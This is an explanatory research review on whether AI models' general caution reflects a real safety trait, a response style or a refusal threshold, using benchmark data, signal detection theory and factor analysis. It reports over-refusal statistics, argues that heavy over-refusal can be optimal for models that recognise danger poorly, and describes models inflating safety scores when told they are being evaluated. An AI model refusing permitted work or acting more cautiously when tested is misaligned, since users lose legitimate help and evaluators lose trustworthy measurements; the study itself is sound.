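# Whether general caution in AI systems is measurement noise or a real safety disposition

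## What is general caution, and why is its status disputed?

General caution is an AI model's broad tendency to refuse, hold off, hedge or ask rather than act, across unrelated kinds of request. Models differ considerably in how cautious they are. One will decline a question about picking locks, add warnings to an answer about ibuprofen and ask for confirmation before renaming a file, while another will answer both questions and rename the file. Researchers disagree about what these differences mean, and the disagreement starts with how safety tests are scored. If a test contains only harmful requests and awards a point for each refusal, a model that refuses everything, even requests for recipes, gets the same perfect score as a model that can identify dangerous requests and refuses only those. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) described a model that refuses every prompt as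 "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

One view is that general caution contaminates safety scores and should be subtracted from them. The opposite view is that people should want a readiness to hold back in a capable system whose mistakes may be irreversible.

Refusal is the bluntest of several forms of caution. If an employee asks an AI system to free up space on a company server, the system can refuse outright. It can hedge by doing the task but adding warnings and qualifications. If asked whether anyone still uses a certain folder, it can abstain because it lacks the information to answer. It can ask which files matter. It can prepare the deletion but hold it until a person approves. Or it can choose the reversible option and move the files to an archive instead of erasing them.

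Tests often miss these distinctions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorts responses into six types, including refusal, clarification and "safe help", where a model gives limited assistance instead of what the user wanted. The paper notes that standard evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal, although a model that asks one may go on to help.

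Caution can also go wrong in two ways. A model over-refuses when it declines or holds a request or action that was safe and authorised, and it under-refuses when it carries out one that it should have declined or held.

### What safety tests score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. In the most common type, the prompts ask for something harmful and the model passes by refusing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight benchmarks. Five reward refusing harmful requests, one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and the other two concern truthfulness and harm that depends on context. A model that refused every prompt would score well on the first five and fail the sixth, and a plain average would still overstate its safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can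 raise its aggregate safety score by refusing more requests indiscriminately.

Over-refusal tests detect models that refuse harmless requests. Their basic design pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. XSTest, the early standard, has 250 harmless prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, including homonyms, figures of speech, violence inside video games, and questions about history. Its 200 dangerous prompts are minimal edits of the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" (a running computer program) becomes "kill a person". Both sets are necessary because a model that answers everything would get full marks on the harmless prompts.

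In 2023, Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and fully complied with none of the dangerous ones. A small model from Mistral fully refused under 1% of the harmless prompts and fully complied with 64% of the dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to words such as "kill" regardless of what the sentence means.

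Writing such prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. A language model with few safety restrictions generated harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each into five that should be harmless but still sound alarming. Three other models judged the rewritten prompts, and the benchmark kept only those that a majority called safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, which a model should answer.

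Both designs have become less useful for comparing models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated for the models it covered, meaning that nearly all of them pass and the scores no longer separate one model from another. Tests that use harmful requests have the same problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four refusal datasets in HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite, and found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of them.

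A model's apparent caution can also come from a separate classifier run by its provider. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on OR-Bench's hard subset, such a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A test of whether caution is a trait of the model has to exclude the prompts blocked by the filter.

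### Why agents raise the stakes

XSTest and OR-Bench test chatbots with single messages, a limit that *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) stresses in its study of systems that use tools. A chatbot's answer usually takes effect through the person who reads it, who can decide not to act on a bad answer or can rephrase a question after a needless refusal. Röttger and colleagues could therefore reasonably write that over-refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself", and that developers might tolerate some of it in exchange for a much safer model.

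An agent, meaning a system that runs commands, edits files or sends messages over many steps, acts without a person in between, so a mistaken payment takes effect at once. A needless halt can also do damage, for example by leaving two incomplete copies of a database the agent was moving. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that an agent must decide whether any action is warranted before it decides how to act, and that most agent benchmarks score only the action. An agent that is too reluctant declines harmless work or answers from memory when it should have looked something up, while one that is too ready acts when no action is called for.

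Misjudging whether caution is noise or a safety trait does more harm when an AI system acts as an agent. Developers who wrongly dismiss caution as noise may train away the habit that would have prevented an irreversible error. They may also mistake noise for a safety trait and deploy an agent that lectures users about harmless topics such as video games but is careless enough to delete the wrong folder.

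### Three readings of the same tendency

Psychologists met a similar problem in questionnaires. Some people tick "agree" whatever the statement, and so score as both sociable and anxious. This habit of answering in one direction regardless of content is called a response style. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, class response styles as nuisance variables because they lie outside what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The score differences they cause are called nuisance variance. On the response-style reading, general caution is the AI equivalent. A model that refuses requests containing alarming words scores higher on every test of harmful requests, even though it is no better at recognising harm.

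In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models with downloadable weights. Airavata, a small model from India, refused 40.7% of the benign prompts in their OR-Bench evaluation and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the toxic ones. They call refusal rates "a poor proxy" for safety. Airavata is an extreme case, and it shows only that a model can refuse many prompts without being safe.

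On the disposition reading, caution is a real property of the model. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, which appears across settings and can be used to predict new behaviour. The standard example, also used in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), is fragility. A fragile glass breaks when struck, but it is fragile even before anything touches it, and knowing this helps us predict what will happen if it falls. The conditions matter as much as the behaviour, so a model with a cautious disposition should show caution when an action is risky or its consequences are unclear. A model that balks at random has some other property.

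A general disposition to caution could come from training. Stewart and colleagues note that developers deliberately train models to decline harmful requests, which makes refusal a plausible candidate for a real attribute. In related research, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity, and lists risk aversion among 28 propensities worth measuring.

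On the threshold reading, caution is an adjustable setting, like a dial that controls how much smoke sets off an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but also causes more false alarms from burnt toast. The quality of the sensor is separate from this setting. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, calls the threshold the criterion (how much evidence triggers a response) and distinguishes it from sensitivity (how well behaviour separates cases that call for holding back from those that do not). When Röttger and colleagues gave the Mistral model a safety-minded system prompt, its full refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, and its full refusals of harmless ones from 0.8% to 9.6%. Both rates rose, as they would if the threshold for refusing had dropped, although the increase was far larger for dangerous prompts.

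If caution is a setting, the right amount depends on the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalises this with an "ideal band". A model succeeds at a task when its propensity falls inside the band, and too much hurts as well as too little. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain $10, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious agent that takes the $10 and a reckless one that tries for the $500 both do worse on average than an agent that tries for the $30. Different payoffs would move the band, so a system that doses patients should not have the same threshold as one that recommends films.

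The threshold and disposition readings overlap, because a threshold that a model keeps across settings is a stable tendency. Their defenders disagree about whether more caution is better. Those who favor the disposition reading think it generally makes a capable agent safer, while those who favor the threshold reading want to know the downsides first.

### What each reading predicts

The readings disagree about things that researchers can check.

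| | Response style | Disposition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations across tests | High wherever refusing earns the point or the format is the same, whatever the topic | Refusing, asking and holding go together, even across different formats | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together; skill at telling them apart varies separately |
| Stability across prompts and settings | Lasts only while the kind of test stays the same | Survives new wording and new settings, and responds to risk | Shifts readily with instructions |
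| Prediction of agent behaviour | Little or none | Cautious models commit fewer harmful acts in new tasks | Forecasts how often an agent acts, not how well it chooses |
| Effect of removing it | Scores become more accurate and nothing of value goes | Scores forecast worse, and retrained models do more harm | Fewer over-refusals, more under-refusals |

Correlations are the weakest of these tests, because under all three readings a model that refuses a lot on one benchmark should refuse a lot on the next. It is more useful to look at which benchmarks correlate. Researchers check for convergence, where benchmarks for the same concept rank models alike, and for discrimination, where benchmarks for different concepts do not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement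 between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Two refusal benchmarks may therefore agree partly because their answers are scored in the same way.

People's response styles are stable over time and consistent across traits, according to earlier research cited in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* (Seitz, Spengler and Meiser, 2025). A model that refuses at the same rate month after month could therefore have either a response style or a disposition. Testing the model on a different kind of behaviour, such as leaving a file alone instead of writing a refusal, would tell the two apart.

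Prediction is therefore the most telling of the four. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes reliability from predictive validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same score twice, and it has predictive validity if the score forecasts the later or real-world behaviour that people use it to judge. A test can be reliable without having predictive validity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests reproduce benchmark scores but do not show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment. Such prediction is possible in principle. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models towards or away from tendencies such as risk aversion, measured the shift on one set of questions, and successfully predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. But a tendency just induced by an experimenter should be easier to trace than one that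 came from training.

Caution can be removed from the scores or from the model itself. An analyst can partial it out of the scores, statistically subtracting the part of each score that general refusing predicts, and then check whether the adjusted scores predict safe behaviour better or worse than the raw ones. Research on people gives reason to be wary of this method. Seitz and colleagues explain that correcting personality scores for socially desirable answering in this way removes a considerable share of the real trait. A developer can also train caution out of the model and count over-refusals and under-refusals before and after. If over-refusals fall and under-refusals stay the same, the caution was not making the model safer. If under-refusals rise, someone has to judge how much harm each one does.

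## How can a model refuse more without recognising danger better?

Suppose a developer retrains a model and finds that it now refuses 98% of harmful requests instead of 90%. The model may have become better at recognising danger, or it may have started refusing on weaker evidence, in which case it will also refuse more harmless requests. The developer cannot tell which happened from the refusal rate for harmful requests alone.

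Signal detection theory separates refusing more from recognising danger better. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how it helped explain disagreements among radiologists. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The reason was unclear until researchers found that some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

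### Two rates and two numbers

The theory applies to any task with two kinds of case and a yes-or-no response. Here, harmful requests are the signal, harmless requests are the noise, and refusing counts as "yes".

| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss is an under-refusal and a false alarm is an over-refusal. The term "correct rejection" is awkward here because it means that the model rightly answered a harmless request. Two rates describe the whole table. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

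The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of danger, which we can plot on a line, with more evidence further to the right. Harmless requests form a bell curve towards the left and harmful ones form another towards the right. The curves overlap because some harmless requests look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, so H is the share of the harmful curve beyond the threshold, and FA is the share of the harmless curve beyond it.

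Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. To calculate it from the two rates we need the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Put the harmless peak at 0, the harmful peak at d' and the threshold at k, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. Then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the threshold:

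d' = z(H) − z(FA)

Adding them gives d' − 2k, and multiplying by −½ gives k − d'/2, the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks. This is the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

When refusal is scored as the response, a negative c means the model refuses on relatively weak evidence, and a positive c means it refuses only on strong evidence. Dong and colleagues score acting as the response, so their signs are reversed and a positive c means reluctance to act.

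Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 98% and 30%. Model A's d' is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and its c is 0. Model B's d' is 2.05 + 0.52 = 2.58 and its c is −0.76. The two models are almost equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but B refuses more of both because its threshold is lower.

On a test made up only of harmful requests, B scores 98% and A scores 90%. Adding harmless requests and averaging the two scores does not solve the problem, because A then scores 90% and B 84%. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a parallel case from memory research, in which one person gets 84% of answers right and another 74%, although both have a d' of about 2. Wixted argues that every accuracy score, including percent correct, assumes a theory of how people make decisions, even if that theory is left unstated.

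Real models differ in the same way. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that cannot be answered from the documents supplied. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable ones and failed to refuse 4.3% of the unanswerable ones. The figures for o4-mini, also from OpenAI, were 17.8% and 21.5%. The formulas give a d' of about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini, and a c of about −1.0 and +0.1. So o4-mini discriminated somewhat better, but the two models differed mainly in their threshold. *RefusalBench* concludes that current models cannot optimise for safety and helpfulness at the same time. That holds for a given d', but a model with a higher d' could make fewer errors of both kinds.

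A model can discriminate better and still be less accurate. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. In this study, d' measures how well a model's predictions separate the requests it later refused from those it didn't. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a d' of 3.29, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 2.40. But Llama's predictions were right 80.0% of the time, against 88.9% for GPT-5.2, because Llama predicted refusal so readily (c = −0.86).

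### When a low threshold is the right one

Psychologists call c a measure of response bias. In this theory, "bias" is not a criticism and describes only where the threshold lies. Whether the threshold is a good one depends on how serious the errors are and how common harmful requests are.

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose that correct responses cost nothing. Given some evidence x, answering risks the cost of a miss and refusing risks the cost of a false alarm. The model should therefore refuse when

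P(harmful given x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless given x) × cost of a false alarm

Bayes' rule makes the first probability proportional to p times the likelihood of seeing x from a harmful request, and the second proportional to (1 − p) times the likelihood of seeing x from a harmless one. Rearranging gives the rule:

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm] / [p × cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the request is harmful than if it is harmless. The quantity on the right is usually written β. When the two bell curves have the same spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d' times the distance from the midpoint, so the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d'. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives the same result for human decisions.

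Put more simply, the model should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds the loss from a needless refusal divided by the sum of the losses from a needless refusal and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1%.

For a model with A's sensitivity, the best thresholds vary widely:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
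|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 10 | −0.90 | 99% | 35% |
| 1% | 1 | +1.79 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 1,000 | −0.90 | 99% | 35% |

A c of 0 therefore has no special merit. If harmful requests are rare and answering one is no worse than a needless refusal, the model should let most of them through. If one request in a hundred is harmful and answering it is a thousand times worse than a needless refusal, the model should refuse about a third of harmless requests. Model B's threshold would be best if half of all requests were harmful and answering a harmful one were about seven times as bad as a needless refusal.

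Locke and Robinson show that the best threshold can be a biased one. They reanalysed an experiment in which people classified tones as high or low and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as a low one. The c that would have earned the most was about −0.4, a clear bias towards answering "high". Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13. Those with clinically significant symptoms averaged 0.05, which is nearly unbiased but further from the best value.

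The best c is ln(β) divided by d', so a model that is bad at recognising danger should have a more extreme threshold than one that is good at it. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A model with a d' of 1 should then refuse 96% of harmless requests, while a model with a d' of 4 should refuse only 8%. A high over-refusal rate can therefore be the correct policy for a model that recognises danger poorly, and the way to lower it safely is to improve that recognition.

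None of this shows that existing models set their thresholds by weighing costs. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this by asking factual questions of 12 checkpoints, or saved training stages, of small open models. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. When t was 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have risen. The models barely responded to t even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct.

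Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as t rose, but at the higher values of t they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. A developer can also choose a threshold with the consequences in mind and train the model to follow it. But a model that is often cautious may just be responding to the wording of its prompt, so a high rate of caution is not evidence that the caution suits the stakes.

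### What system prompts change

Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research that found a judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth ask much the same question about AI models, with the system prompt in place of the judge's instructions.

The experiment used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse unsafe requests, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, respect the hierarchy of instructions, distrust quoted text, give safe partial help, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt named a priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"), an explicit one stated when it applied, and the third level added what to do in uncertain cases.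 Thirteen models received the same requests under different prompts, and refusals counted as "yes" responses in the analysis.

The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
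| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The average refusal threshold, c, fell from 0.55 under the Answer prompts to 0.30 under the Refuse prompts, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with the study's average ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (d' of about 2.4), this shift raises refusals from about 74% to 81% of unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% of safe ones. d' differed less between the prompt families, and the direction of the difference varied from model to model.

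Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 with the vaguest to 0.36 with the most detailed, while d' hardly changed. Some of this effect may come from mentioning refusal rather than from clarity, because the most detailed Answer prompts include an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests and the vague ones don't mention refusal.

The figures for frontier models are much less certain than the rest. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests each, 600 unsafe and 250 safe. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. The 28 requests that all 13 models answered include just eight unsafe ones, so a different response to one of them changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d' of 4.08, the highest in the study, is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with the open models on the full set.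 The main pattern is better supported, since it appeared in the ten open models alone and again when the analysis used only the 28 shared requests.

A company deploying a model can effectively change how often it refuses by editing the system prompt, but this does little to help the model recognise danger. To make the model both refuse fewer safe requests and answer fewer dangerous ones, the company will usually need a different model or further training.

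There are exceptions, such as the safety-minded prompt that raised the Mistral model's refusal rates on both safe and unsafe prompts in the XSTest experiments. By the formulas, it mostly lowered the threshold (c fell from about 1.6 to 0.1), but it also seems to have improved discrimination (d' rose from about 1.7 to 2.5).

Instructions reliably shift c, as the threshold reading of general caution predicts. But c varies far more between models than between prompts, so each model seems to have its own base level of readiness to refuse, which prompts raise or lower. A stable base level would fit either a disposition or a response style, and written refusals alone are not enough to distinguish the two. The effect sizes also depend on which models and prompts Gupta and Tanwisuth compared. Their models range from a 4-billion-parameter system to the frontier, whereas their prompts are all sensible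 instructions that a real company might use. A prompt telling models to refuse everything would have moved c much further.

### Where the theory fits badly

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that we cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no data. We need graded responses, such as confidence ratings, which show how the same observer would perform at several thresholds. If we plot z(H) against z(FA) at those thresholds, equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1.

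In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran this test on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. Refusals may behave differently from factual recall, but suppose their slope is 0.6. If model A then lowered its threshold until it refused 30% of harmless requests, it would refuse 96% of harmful ones. Its calculated d' would fall from 2.56 to 2.26, even though it recognised danger as well as before.

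The small differences in d' between prompt families may partly reflect differences in c if the distributions for harmful and harmless prompts have unequal widths. The Answer prompts had a d' of 2.46 and the Evidence prompts 2.25, but the Answer prompts also had the highest c. At a slope of 0.6, a difference of 0.25 in c would by itself create a gap of about 0.12 in d'. Gupta and Tanwisuth's curves cannot show whether this happened, because they calculated the curves by assuming equal widths instead of varying a threshold directly. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating refusals, did vary a threshold. Requiring more evidence before refusing slightly reduced over-refusal and weakened protection against harmful prompts, which is broadly consistent with the theory but does not establish the widths of the distributions.

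Sorting every response into "refused" or "did not refuse" can also hide caution. In the system-prompt study, about a third of all responses were clarifying questions, and the calculation of d' and c counted these as non-refusals, along with safe partial help. A model that responded to a dangerous request by asking what the user intended therefore scored a miss. Prompts that encouraged clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Because general caution includes asking as well as refusing, a model could become more cautious overall while its c indicated less caution.

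What counts as a refusal can also change which model looks better. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals cut GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%, because GPT-5.2 often declined one part of a request and helped with another.

Labelling errors distort d' and c less than one might expect, because mistaking one kind of non-refusal for another changes neither. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a small Llama model to classify the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on only 72 of 105. Most of the disagreements were over responses the rater had labelled safe help, where the model matched 5 of 27 labels. But in 16 of those 22 disagreements, the model's label was compliance or clarification, which also count as non-refusals.

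Finally, both d' and c depend on which requests a test includes. Suppose model A's 10% false-alarm rate came from ordinary harmless requests, such as recipes. A new test replaces these with harmless requests that sound alarming and lie one standard deviation closer to the harmful ones. Model A keeps the same threshold and still refuses 90% of harmful requests, but it now refuses 39% of the harmless ones, so its d' drops to 1.56 and its c to −0.50. The model would seem to have become more cautious and less perceptive, although only the requests had changed. Dong and colleagues built a test with a common scale of evidence for this reason. Without such a scale, c can rank models that answered the same requests, but it cannot show whether a model is more cautious on one benchmark than on another.

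## Do safety benchmarks mostly measure willingness to refuse?

If models differ mainly in their threshold for refusing, the ones that refuse the most harmful requests should also refuse the most harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found this pattern in 2024 when they ran OR-Bench on 32 models. The rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo shows the same trade-off over time. An early 2023 release refused 57% of the safe prompts in the hard subset. The 2024 release refused only 13% of them, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. A few models did not fit the pattern, including the GPT-4 family, which refused about as few safe prompts as the 2024 GPT-3.5-turbo but many more toxic ones.

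Newer models and new prompts give a similar result. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated its own harmful and harmless prompts so that no model could have memorised them. The scores it lists for 14 models give a rank correlation of about 0.78 between handling harmful prompts safely and refusing harmless ones. Claude 3.5 handled 99% of the harmful prompts safely but refused 32% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but handled only 56% of the harmful ones safely.

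These results concern two kinds of prompt. Researchers need to compare many benchmarks at once to find out how much of the other behavior called safety depends on the same tendency.

### Scoring a model with item response theory

A pass rate counts every prompt equally, although nearly all models refuse some harmful requests and few refuse others. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam research, estimates the difficulty of each prompt and the ability of each model together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a version called the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a model earns the point on a prompt is

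P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination determines how sharply that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 62% of the time if a is 0.5 and 88% of the time if a is 2. The logarithm of the odds of passing is a(θ − b), which is why researchers give ability in units called logits.

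The term "ability" comes from exams, but on a safety benchmark it means only a tendency to give the responses that earn points. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the same statistical model to six benchmarks and called θ a "latent safety ability". One of the six consists of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons, and wrong answers count as safe, so an AI model that knew no biology would appear to have a high safety ability.

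### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 prompts in eight benchmarks. They first estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every prompt they kept.

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, that could produce the correlations among a set of scores. Each score has a loading, which gives the strength and direction of its relationship to a factor. If there is only one factor, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose two benchmarks reward refusing and each have a loading of 0.9, while a third rewards answering harmless requests and has a loading of −0.8. The first two should correlate at 0.81, and each should correlate with the third at −0.72.

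The actual figures for the refusal benchmarks are close to this. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench's hard subset range from −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

A single factor does not explain the whole suite, however. It accounts for 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, compared with 69% for two factors and 77% for three. It also fits badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual correlations, is 0.32, and a close fit would be below 0.06.

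| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB (harmful requests in varied styles), OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

Willingness to refuse can't explain all the benchmark scores. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlate at about 0.5 with scores on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The factor these two benchmarks share has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so refusing doesn't explain why their scores correlate. Contextual harm is more closely related to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.65.

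### How much of the difference is threshold?

The negative correlations with OR-Bench are the study's best evidence for the artifact view. If models differed mainly in how well they recognise danger, the better ones would refuse more harmful requests and answer more harmless ones, so the two scores would rise together.

Signal detection theory allows a rough estimate of how far threshold outweighs recognition. With refusing as the response, the formulas for d' and c rearrange to

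z(share of harmful requests refused) = d'/2 − c

z(share of harmless requests answered) = d'/2 + c

If the ability to recognise danger (d') and the refusal threshold (c) vary independently across models, the threshold accounts for (1 − r)/2 of the variance in the two measured quantities, where r is the correlation between those quantities. When r is −0.7, the threshold accounts for 85% of the variance and differences in recognising danger account for the other 15%.

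This estimate is crude because it treats the abilities from two benchmarks as if they were these z-scores and assumes that both sets of prompts share one scale of evidence. OR-Bench's hard subset also favours the threshold explanation, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Such prompts lie near the boundary, where a small change in threshold alters many responses. Even so, the correlation would be positive only if recognition varied more than the threshold, and the observed correlation is strongly negative.

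Averages are also hard to interpret when their component scores tend to move in opposite directions. The mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18 under normal scoring. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a model earns points for refusing harmless requests, raises the mean to 0.78, but the combined score then measures strictness rather than safety. The reversal also lets a short test of 25 prompts reproduce the models' ranking on the combined score more accurately, with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79.

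### Doubts about the factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two factors. One version of a standard test for the number of factors gives three and another gives two. They also analysed the individual prompts without first calculating an ability for each benchmark. A second factor greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little. Two factors scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity.

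They also warn that the factor names are "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs". "Contextual harm" is the most doubtful name. AdvBench contains plainly harmful requests and should belong with HarmBench, but it shares a scoring method with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. For both, a program searches the responses for set phrases. Language models judge the responses to all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, and to none of the benchmarks on the other two factors. The three factors may therefore partly reflect how the responses were scored. Desai and colleagues' finding that a shared scoring format predicts agreement better than a shared concept makes this more plausible.

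The 47% also depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. Most of them reward refusing harmful requests, which helps make refusal the largest source of variation. A suite with five truthfulness tests could have had a different first factor.

### Raising a safety score by asking for caution

Correlations between models don't show what would happen if one model became more cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with 196 direct harmful requests from HarmBench. They used a system prompt to tell models they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. One version of the prompt was a plain instruction, another assigned a persona, and a third offered an incentive.

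When the instruction applied to every request, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. A rise of 1.69 lifts a model's chance of passing a prompt of average discrimination (a = 1) from 50% to 84%. The instruction contained no information about which requests were dangerous, yet the models' scores improved as if they had become much safer.

The researchers also tested whether response patterns would expose the models. Their statistic detects improbable combinations, such as failing easy prompts while passing difficult ones, which can indicate cheating in human exams. Set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged 35% of the runs with blanket caution and only 18% to 20% of those with the plain or persona prompt. It flagged 90% when models were cautious about only one category of harm, because their responses were unusually strict in that category and normal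 elsewhere. Blanket caution raises the chance of refusing each prompt, so it produces the same pattern as higher ability.

An auditor who knew the model's previous ability could do better by comparing it with a new estimate from 40 prompts, which detected 84% of the blanket-caution runs. But this comparison shows only that the model has changed. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it could not show whether the model had become better at recognising danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth's work on system prompts suggests that most of the change would have been in the threshold.

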